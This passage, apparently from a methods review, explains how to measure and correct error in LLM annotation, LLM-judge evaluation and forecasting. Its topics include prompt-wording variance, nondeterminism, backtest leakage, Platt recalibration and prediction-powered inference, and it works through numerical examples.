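In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) counts prompts as versions of one question only if they keep the same task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. A new rating scale can change what the number means, so it belongs in a separate comparison. Having someone who hasn't seen the model's answers check the wordings beforehand also helps, because researchers who have seen the results may be tempted to dismiss a wording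 that gave an odd one as a bad paraphrase.

A test of variation should include some changes that ought to move the number. Xia and colleagues compared ten ways of getting a confidence score for a model's answer. Most gave steady scores when the prompt or the answer was reworded, but they also gave similar scores to answers with different meanings. A method that always returned 50% would pass the rewording test. For a forecast that an event will happen within a year, one can shorten the deadline to a month and check that the probability falls.

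### Temperature 0 and silent updates

At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable token, yet the same prompt can still produce different text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from an AI company, traces this to rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

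A server processes many users' requests together, and the number of requests affects how it divides up its sums. How busy the server is can therefore change the token probabilities very slightly. This usually makes no difference to the output, but when two tokens are almost tied, the other one may win, and all the text after it can then differ. (The requests are in separate prompts, so this is a different effect from putting several items in one prompt.)

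Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they diverged: 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company rewrote the server's calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the load, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the new version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

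Someone using a commercial service can't make that change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and type of processors also affect the output, especially in reasoning models, where a tiny rounding difference early on can lead to a different line of reasoning. Rounding has far fewer chances to change the answer when the model writes only a number of one or two tokens. But even if every run at temperature 0 returns 70%, the runs don't show how close the model came to writing 60%.

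Model updates can also change the answers from one month to the next. Suppose a company uses a model to forecast the probability of an outage each month, and the forecast rises from 12% in March to 18% in April. If the provider replaced the model in between without saying so, the company can't tell whether the risk went up or the new model just gives higher probabilities.

Choosing a dated version of the model helps, where the provider offers one. Zhu's judge was claude-haiku-4-5-20251001. But *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) defines a judge as the combination of model version, chat template, rubric, decoding method, answer-reading code and serving software, and counts a change to any of these as a new judge.

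A more direct safeguard is to rerun the same set of old prompts each month. If those answers have also risen by about six points on average, the company should suspect that a change in the model caused the rise. The old prompts should preferably be about ratings or hypothetical events, since a newer model may have learned how real events turned out. When the company switches models on purpose, it can run both versions on the same prompts for a while before dropping the old one.

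### Splitting the variance

To separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation, an analyst can put every item through every wording, with at least two runs of each. Statisticians call this a crossed design. With 100 items, five wordings and two runs, it takes 1,000 calls. The analysis treats each score as a sum:

score = mean + item + wording + item-by-wording + repeat

The item term is the part the analyst wants, such as one company being at more risk than another. The wording term is the shift that a particular wording adds to every item's number. The item-by-wording term is an extra shift for a particular item, as when a phrase is associated with an attack that only one of the companies has suffered. The repeat term is the variation between identical runs. Exam researchers have long used this approach, called generalizability theory, and *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability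 in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies it to exam answers marked by people and by language models.

If the terms are independent, their variances add up. An analysis of variance, which most statistics packages can do, gives a mean square (MS) for each term. With w wordings and r runs of each, the variances are

V_repeat = MS_repeat

V_item-by-wording = (MS_item-by-wording − MS_repeat) / r

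V_item = (MS_item − MS_item-by-wording) / (w × r)

Suppose the three mean squares are 0.20, 0.50 and 6.50, with five wordings and two runs. The repeat variance is then 0.20, the item-by-wording variance is 0.15 and the item variance is 0.60. If the analyst averages all the runs for each item, the reliability of that average is

V_item / (V_item + V_item-by-wording / w + V_repeat / (w × r))

The table compares four designs using these variances. Its last column also allows for the wording's overall shift, with an assumed variance of 0.05.

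| Design | Calls per item | Reliability for rankings | Reliability for levels and cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run of one wording | 1 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Ten runs of one wording | 10 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Two runs of five wordings | 10 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| One run of ten wordings | 10 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Repeating a single wording can't raise the reliability for rankings above 0.80, which is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.15). For the same number of calls, using more wordings always does at least as well as repeating fewer. The pilot still needs two runs of each wording, because with only one the analyst can't separate the repeat term from the item-by-wording term. *Brittlebench* (2026) ran each combination once, so it describes its estimate of the effect of wording as an upper bound. After the pilot, it is usually better to spend the money on more wordings, each run once.

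Reliability also depends on how much the items differ, just as the ICC does. If the item variance were 0.15 instead of 0.60, the design with two runs of five wordings would have a reliability of 0.75, although the model's errors would be the same size. In one of Zhu's simulations, a judge that got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong had an average reliability of anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on the spread of the answers it marked. (This was a measure of how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers.)

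For this reason Zhu objects to a rule in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) that treats low reliability as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge" and sets the acceptable level at 0.7. The objection seems right to the extent that the same judge could pass on one set of answers and fail on another. Publishing the variances along with the ratio is safer.

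### Rankings, levels and cutoffs

A wording that adds four points to every probability leaves the ranking of the companies unchanged but can change decisions based on a cutoff. When levels or cutoffs matter, the analyst therefore has to add V_wording / w to the denominator of the reliability formula. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) makes the same distinction between relative and absolute reliability.

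These shifts can be large. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found that more detailed prompts lowered judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points on a classification task. Design choices rarely affected accuracy, so checking accuracy alone would have missed most of this.

Adding more items doesn't reduce the error from the wording either. Suppose the analyst averages the scores of 400 items, using one run of one wording. With the variances above, the ordinary standard error would be √(0.95/400), or 0.05. Including the wording's shift raises it to √(0.05 + 0.95/400), or 0.23. With 4,000 items, the ordinary standard error would fall to 0.015, but the one that includes the wording's shift would still be about 0.22.

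Messing found this pattern with models judging chatbot conversations from Chatbot Arena, taking the right value to be the average over all the judges and wordings tested. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals based on one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 conversations. With 2,000, they contained the right value only 78% of the time, because the larger sample had made them narrower around the wrong number.

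The variance of the overall shift is also the hardest to estimate, because each wording provides only one observation of the shift, however many items there are. Zhu simulated studies with 210 answers and three wordings, where the true variance was about 0.18. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.18, so they were often off by as much as the true variance. By the usual approximation, the standard deviation would fall to about 70% of the true variance with five wordings and about 47% with ten. The item-by-wording variance is much easier to estimate, since every item adds information about it.

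### How large the parts are in practice

In most of the studies that compare them, the choice of model matters more than the wording. Messing had three judges rate 141 chatbot responses for safety, using several wordings and repeated runs. The variance of the average rating divided up as follows:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Differences between judges | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
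| Judges disagreeing about particular items | 16.7% |
| Wordings affecting judges differently | 12.4% |
| Wording's overall shift | under 0.5% |

The 12.4% means that the same rewording moved different judges by different amounts, so the last row doesn't show that wording was harmless. Anyone using a single judge would get that judge's shift in full. Studies that vary one thing at a time to save money, as *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) does with the prompt, the model and the sampling, can't detect this kind of interaction. The table also describes an average over many items, where variation between runs mostly cancels out. For single ratings, Messing found that variation between runs was a large component.

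Messing then used the variances to compare 360 possible designs. Compared with a single judge and wording, using three judges and three wordings, with one run of each combination, cut the standard error by 49% and took nine times as many model calls. Using five wordings, three judges and eight runs took 120 times as many calls as the single-judge design and cut the error by only another 5%.

*Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) found a similar pattern when several companies' models scored the same texts. On average, 34.4% of the variance came from real differences between the texts. Another 33.4% came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and the remaining 32.2% came from a mix of disagreement about particular texts and random variation. Sentiment was an exception. The texts accounted for 74% of the variance in its scores, perhaps because the models had a clearer shared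 idea of what they were scoring.

The effect of wording persists under more careful measurement. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) had two open models judge 40 items under 48 prompts, in both answer orders and with four runs each. The effect of the prompt was clearly above zero for both judges, and this result held with 24 prompts of two new types. In a separate test, letting one of the judges reason before answering increased the variation between runs.

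Most of the evidence on how much forecasts vary comes from repeated runs. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance was between responses rather than between repeated forecasts for the same response. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran a forecasting agent repeatedly on 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and the forecasts for a question had an average standard deviation of about four percentage points. The agent's reasons were a little less steady. When it cited the same factor in several runs, that factor pushed the forecast in a consistent direction in 86% to 88% of cases.

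In *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026), each forecast from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was the median of five samples. Rerunning the model with a new random seed still changed the forecasts by six points on average, and 12% of them switched to predicting the other outcome. Neither figure includes the effect of rewording the question, so both are best read as minimum estimates of how much the forecasts vary.

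Repeated runs are more useful for comparing two similar models or prompts on the same questions. The difficulty of the questions then largely cancels out, and much of what remains is random variation between answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. Two models with about 50% accuracy have to differ by 11 percentage points for the result to be significant if the analyst doesn't match their answers problem by problem. Matching the answers and averaging repeated runs lowers this threshold to between two and four points.

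### When the answer reader is at fault

Some of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the method used to score the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 wordings of the instructions. On one set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% when software scored it by comparing the token probabilities of the answer options. When another model graded the written answers instead, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across wordings fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

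Messing found an extreme case on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Four wordings produced accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies were cut off before they gave an answer. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust to wording than people thought, which is fair for average accuracy but less so for individual answers. When people checked a sample of the answers, they found that the model was right under all 12 wordings or wrong under all 12 for 88% of the questions in the most consistent set, but only 52% in the least consistent. As with decisions made in different batches, the average can stay steady while many individual answers change. Some of these changes may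 be ordinary variation between runs, since each wording seems to have been run only once.

Such reading errors are less likely when the forecast is in a JSON field, but a misread unit can still look like an effect of wording. It is worth reading the raw replies before attributing an outlier to the model.

### What to report

A published number should come with the model version, dates and settings from the log, and the full text of every wording, including any the analyst dropped and the reason for dropping it. Missing replies can change a result a good deal. Zhu's judge correctly passed or failed 92.8% of the answers for which it returned readable verdicts, but counting the unreadable replies as errors lowers that to 79.5%.

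The spread across wordings needs to be reported separately from the spread across runs. For an average score, the analyst can give the average under each wording. For rankings or decisions, the share of items that change places or cross the cutoff when the wording changes is more useful.

Confidence intervals should usually treat the item as the unit, because replies about the same item are not independent. With the variances in the worked example, treating a thousand replies about 100 items as independent gives a standard error of 0.03 for the average score. Averaging the ten replies for each item and calculating the standard error from the 100 averages gives 0.08. Allowing for the wording's overall shift as well raises it to 0.13. If several items share a source or an event, the analyst should keep them together when resampling the data. Zhu's answers came from a small number of exam questions,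 so the intervals come from resampling whole questions.

The right interval also depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A company that cares only about its own 40 suppliers can treat them as fixed and report the variation from wordings and runs. An interval for how well the model assesses suppliers in general also has to account for the choice of those 40.

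Intervals based only on reruns are too narrow for general claims. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents, calculates its intervals from reruns of the same 89 tasks. For 4 of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, these intervals do not overlap. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and the software around each model, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

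A single forecast has no other items to resample, so the spread across wordings is the main thing to report. For the outage question, the analyst might write "14%, the average of five wordings that gave 11%, 12%, 14%, 16% and 17%, with two runs of each". This range is not a confidence interval for the true risk, because all five wordings could lead the model to use the same wrong figure for how often similar companies have outages.

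## Testing accuracy and correcting errors

A model can answer consistently and still be wrong. Checking its accuracy requires outcomes for forecasts and human labels for ratings. The same data can then be used to correct some of the errors.

### How answers leak into a backtest

The safest test is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Waiting for the outcomes can take months, so researchers often run a backtest instead. The model forecasts events that have already happened, but is supposed to use only information from before a chosen date. If it has access to information that reveals the outcomes, the test no longer measures forecasting.

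Training data is one source of leaks, so evaluators usually pick questions that resolved after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data supposedly ends. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that published cutoffs are only approximate. They asked a version of GPT-4o when Biden had met Xi in 2023. The model's stated cutoff was October 2023, and it reported no meeting. When the system prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model gave the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since in October the press had already discussed a November visit. The model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff.

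A common check for leaks is to compare a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, ran a similar comparison on five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. The models could not have memorised any of the outcomes, yet four of the five did better on the earlier half of the questions, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd. A model's training data is more useful for predicting the months just after the cutoff than later ones, and this produces the same pattern in the scores as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that more data from the same backtest cannot separate the two effects.

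Their remedies need outside information. If the exact training cutoff is known, the analyst can look for a sudden jump in error at that date, because ordinary knowledge should go out of date gradually. Otherwise, the analyst can compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before all the events in the test. If the tested model's Brier score worsens by 0.05 from the earlier questions to the later ones and the comparison model's worsens by 0.03, leakage accounts for about 0.02, assuming that both models' ordinary knowledge fades at the same rate. Short economic series may not have enough data for such comparisons, as *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) points out for models that read central-bank statements.

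Even faint traces of the outcome in a model's training data can distort its accuracy score. Suppose a model would give 40% to an event that happened, but these traces raise its forecast to 70%, halfway to certainty. Its Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.09, which is 75% of the improvement it would get from forecasting 100%.

### Leaks from search results and from the questions

Search engines let users exclude pages published after a given date, but these filters often let later information through. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, ran searches for 393 resolved Metaculus questions, with the filter set to the day each question opened. Google returned at least one page that revealed the answer for 41% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 55%. Some pages had been updated without a new date. In one case, a list of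 related stories beside an old article about missiles mentioned the launch that settled the question.

El Lahib and colleagues then had a model forecast 93 questions whose answers had appeared in Google search results. Its Brier score was 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read only pages with strong leaks. Leaks should have a smaller average effect on a normal backtest, because many questions have no such page and a forecaster would usually read clean pages as well.

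How much a leak matters also depends on the model. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that combines ten forecasts, each based on its own searches. When they removed every search response that a model judge had flagged as a possible leak, the Brier score on ForecastBench questions rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But when they tried gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model on another set of questions, it appeared to beat all the other models, with a score of 0.1076. An audit found that 17% of its searches had leaked information about the outcome, affecting 57% of the questions.

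Filtering search results with a model helps but doesn't remove every leak. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 results that had passed its filter and found leaks in 137 (1.37%). If a forecaster read 50 such results per question and the leaks were spread at random, about half the questions would be affected. A frozen copy of the web from before the question opened is safer, but even then a present-day search engine can leak information through its ranking. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute.

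The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. The question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" could resolve by early 2024 only if the answer was yes, so including it in a set of questions resolved by then gives away the answer. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% in another had this problem. They suggest including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

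Questions that a model writes from old news articles have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One such question, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand, was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024.

### How many questions a comparison needs

Live questions avoid these leaks but accumulate slowly. When Alur and colleagues scored their live test, 64 questions had resolved, too few to distinguish their system's Brier score of 0.100 from the prediction markets' 0.111.

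The number needed depends on how much the difference between two forecasts of the same question varies from one question to the next. In Schoenegger and colleagues' prompt experiment, the standard errors were about 0.0055 on nearly 400 pairs of forecasts, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.11. The earlier formula for the size of a pilot set then gives the number of independent pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

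| True difference in Brier score | Independent pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3,795 |
| 0.01 | 949 |
| 0.02 | 237 |
| 0.05 | 38 |

With 100 pairs, the chance of detecting a true difference of 0.01 is about 15%. The estimated difference would have to reach about 0.022 to be significant, so any significant gain would appear at least twice as large as it is. This is one reason prompts that do well in small tests often do worse later.

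The pairs in the prompt experiment weren't independent, because four models answered the same 100 questions. If the differences for one question have a correlation of 0.3 across the four models, the experiment needs 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 times as many pairs as it would if they were independent. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would then take about 1,800 pairs, or about 450 questions with four models each.

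The outcomes of different questions can also depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of forecasts made in September 2024 about American politics in 2025. A system that treated one candidate's victory as certain would do either very well or very badly on many of these questions. If the test includes enough systems, one that took such a risk and happened to be right is likely to finish first. Testing over several separate periods, each with a new forecast date, makes this less likely.

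Comparing two systems on different questions takes far more data. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.135 on 334 questions, with a standard error of 0.0097. If scores vary that much from question to question, detecting a difference of 0.01 between two systems would take about 4,900 questions for each.

The same study shows that a small test can easily miss a leak. For the 334 questions, its author collected the news afterwards with a date filter. For another 130, the news came from the day each question opened. The models' scores did not differ significantly between the two sets, but the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting leakage only if it changed o3's score by about 0.05.

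Rare events are best scored separately because they can have little effect on the overall Brier score. An insurer, for example, might care much more about them than about even-odds events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a set of 50 even-odds questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. Perfect foresight on the rare events lowers the overall score by only 0.024, while improving the score on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15 lowers the overall score by 0.05.

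### Recalibrating forecasts

If a model's 70% forecasts come true 78% of the time, software can adjust them without a new prompt. The usual method is Platt scaling, a form of logistic regression:

log(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b

Here p is the model's forecast and p′ is the corrected one. The slope a moves forecasts away from 50% if it is above 1 and towards 50% if it is below 1. The shift b raises or lowers all forecasts. With a slope of 1.5 and no shift, a forecast of 0.70 has odds of 0.70/0.30, or 2.33. Raising the odds to the power 1.5 gives 3.56, which is a probability of 3.56/4.56, or 0.78. Similarly, 0.30 becomes 0.22, and 0.50 is unchanged.

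To fit a and b, the analyst takes questions that have already resolved and finds the values that minimise the log loss. Alur and colleagues tested several corrections on 498 ForecastBench questions, where their system's uncorrected Brier score was 0.1140:

| Correction | Slope fixed in advance | Fitted on the same benchmark | Fitted on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
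| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls, so it is more flexible and needs more data. The fixed slope was √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work on combining experts' forecasts, and it gained 0.0064. Platt scaling gained 0.0036 when fitted on the other benchmark, about half its gain when fitted on the same one.

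A gain of 0.0064 can matter in a close contest. The superforecasters scored 0.1110 on these questions, which is better than the system's uncorrected score and worse than its corrected one, although the latter difference was not significant. Correcting the superforecasters' combined forecasts with a slope of about 1.72 improved them as well, so a fair comparison has to correct both sides. Alur and colleagues did this, and their system stayed slightly ahead.

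### When a correction stops working

A correction fitted to one prompt can make another prompt's forecasts worse. Suppose an analyst keeps the slope of 1.5 but switches to a prompt that already produces 78% where the old one produced 70%. The correction then raises the 78% to 87%. If 78% was right, this increases the expected Brier score by 0.008, more than the 0.006 by which the correction reduced it under the old prompt.

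Such changes are realistic. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment, the average distance of forecasts from 50% ranged from 11.9 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the prompt. Models also err in different directions: Alur and colleagues' forecasts were too cautious, while GPT-4o mini was badly overconfident about its answers to factual questions. A new mix of questions can also make the shift b wrong, for example if half of the events happen instead of a third.

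Small samples also make the fitted slope unreliable. If the true slope is 1.5 and about two thirds of the forecasts lie between 27% and 73%, a slope fitted to 100 resolved questions has a standard error of about 0.33, so the analyst could easily get 0.9 or 2.1. With so few questions, a modest fixed slope, or none, is probably better than the fitted one.

Forecasts often come from several sources, such as prediction markets and economic databases. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) fits one slope and one shift to the forecasts from all sources, then adds an extra shift for each source, with a penalty that keeps these extra shifts close to zero. The paper also warns that its historical test may be too optimistic. The test left out one forecast at a time, but forecasts made on other dates for the same question could stay in the fitting data. Leaving out all forecasts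 for a question together avoids this problem.

When a is positive, the correction keeps forecasts in the same order, so it can't make a model better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is also hard to justify for quantities that nobody will observe.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

For ratings, the equivalent of resolved questions is a set of items that people have labelled. Suppose a judge passes 70% of a large batch of answers. On the labelled set, it passed 90% of the good answers and rejected 80% of the bad ones. If the true share of good answers is θ, the judge should pass

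0.90θ + 0.20(1 − θ) = 0.20 + 0.70θ

of them. Setting this equal to 0.70 gives θ = 0.50/0.70, or 71%. In general,

θ = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where sensitivity is the share of good items that the judge passes and specificity is the share of bad items that it rejects.

The correction is small here because the judge's two kinds of error almost cancel out. If the judge had passed 30% of the answers, the true share of good answers would be 0.10/0.70, or 14%, less than half the raw figure. With these error rates, the raw pass rate is accurate only when two thirds of the answers are good; it is too high when fewer are good and too low when more are.

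The error rates are themselves estimates, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula that includes their uncertainty. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected share is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the pass rate on n unlabelled items, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ good items and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ bad ones. Suppose the judge rated 1,000 answers and people labelled 200 others, of which 143 were good and 57 bad. The 95% interval is then 71% ± 7.7 points. An interval based only on the 1,000 ratings would be ± 2.8 points, because it treats the judge as perfect.

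More ratings from the judge hardly narrow the margin. Even an unlimited number would leave it at 6.6 points, because the 200 labels limit how precisely the judge's errors can be estimated. Using the 200 labels alone gives a slightly smaller margin of 6.3 points.

Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on good and bad items must be right more than 85% of the time, even with unlimited ratings, for its corrected ratings to do better than human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

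Correcting two models' scores with the same judge error rates can reverse the comparison between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, used Mistral Large to mark two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but correcting both scores with the same error rates made Gemma appear 33 points worse, with an interval from 49 to 19 points worse. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Gemma, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09, and the correction divides by this number, which magnifies any error about elevenfold. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval for Gemma's advantage from −64 to +53 points, too wide to show which model was better. With an interval this wide, the analyst needs a better judge or many more human labels.

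### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more efficient way to combine many model ratings with a few human ones. The model judge rates every answer, people rate a random sample, and the average difference between their ratings on that sample is used to correct the judge's overall average. Suppose a judge gives 10,000 answers an average of 3.8 out of 5. On 200 other answers from the same source, the judge averages 3.7 and people average 3.3. The corrected estimate is 3.8 + (3.3 − 3.7) = 3.4.

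The correction removes a constant bias such as leniency whatever its size. Precision depends on how much the gap varies from answer to answer. If the judge's scores have little to do with the human ones, including them at full weight can add more noise than it removes. *PPI++* (2023) therefore gives the judge's ratings a weight λ, and *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) writes the estimate as

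λ × (judge's average on unlabelled items) + average of (human score − λ × judge's score) on labelled items

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and λ = 0 gives the human average alone. The next table shows how many human labels the 200 in the example would be equivalent to if human and judge scores vary equally.

| Correlation between judge and people | λ = 1 | Best λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 196 | 265 |
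| 0.82 | 526 | 587 |
| 0.90 | 909 | 971 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.5 makes the estimate slightly worse at full weight but still improves it at about half weight. Software can estimate the best weight, λ, from the labelled items.

In the earlier pass-rate example, with 200 random labels and 1,000 other ratings, prediction-powered inference gives a margin of 4.9 points, compared with 7.7 for the error-rate correction and 6.3 for the human labels alone. Its margin is smaller than the error-rate correction's because it also uses the share of good items in the labelled sample.

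Lee and colleagues show that this is also its weakness. Suppose the analyst deliberately chose a labelled set in which half the answers were bad. The judge would pass 55% of the set and people would pass 50%, so with λ = 1 the method would subtract five points from the judge's 70% and report 65% instead of 71%. The error-rate correction would still give 71%, provided the judge's error rates were the same on both sets. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice with a fresh random sample, while the error-rate correction is safer with an old labelled set that has a different mix of good and bad answers.

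When comparing two models, the analyst should label a random sample of answers from each. In Fiedler's biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 15 points, with an interval from 6 to 24. The judge was so poor that even this better method gave an interval that missed the true lead of 4.8 points.

To calculate confidence intervals, Fiedler recommends repeating the whole correction on each bootstrap sample, with labelled and unlabelled items resampled separately. When two models answered the same questions, the resampling must keep both answers to each question together.

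### When people disagree about the labels

All of these corrections treat the human label as the truth, so they estimate what people would have said, including their mistakes. Suppose a judge makes no errors and passes 71% of the answers, while the people labelling them get 10% of the good answers and 10% of the bad answers wrong. People would then pass 67%, and either correction would move the judge's accurate 71% to 67%.

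At least two people should label some of the items independently before discussing them. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), Cohen's kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert and 0.54 between two people. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), it was 0.405 to 0.469 between the judge and people and 0.395 between two people. *Beyond Social Pressure* concludes that the main problem is unclear cases near the boundary between categories, rather than a systematic failure of the judge. This is plausible, but the two people had only 30 items in common, so their kappa could easily be off by 0.3. Equal kappas also wouldn't rule out bias in the judge, since people may disagree in both directions while the judge always leans the same way.

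What to do next depends on why people disagree. If somebody misread an answer, they can correct the label. If the rubric is unclear, the analyst should rewrite it, and people should relabel the affected items without seeing the judge's scores. El Lahib and colleagues' annotators settled their disagreements by using the rubric to discuss them, which works when there is a right answer.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that an item can have several correct ratings, depending on how a rater reads the instructions. A typical case is judging whether a joke is demeaning. For such items, keeping every label is better than forcing a consensus. If three of five people pass an answer, its human score can be 0.6, and prediction-powered inference works with that score just as it does with 0 or 1. The analyst should state that the result then estimates the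 average share of people who would pass an answer.

Dropping disputed items from a test makes the judge look better than it is. Suppose a fifth of the items are disputed, and the judge agrees with the majority on 95% of the clear items and 60% of the disputed ones. Its overall agreement is 88%, but it would score 95% on a test without the disputed items.

To estimate an overall average, the analyst should spend most of the budget on labelling more items once each, because a second label on the same item adds less information than a label on a new one. Assigning items to people at random prevents one strict person from marking all the answers from one model. If the conclusion changes when the analyst uses only one person's labels, the report should give each person's results separately.
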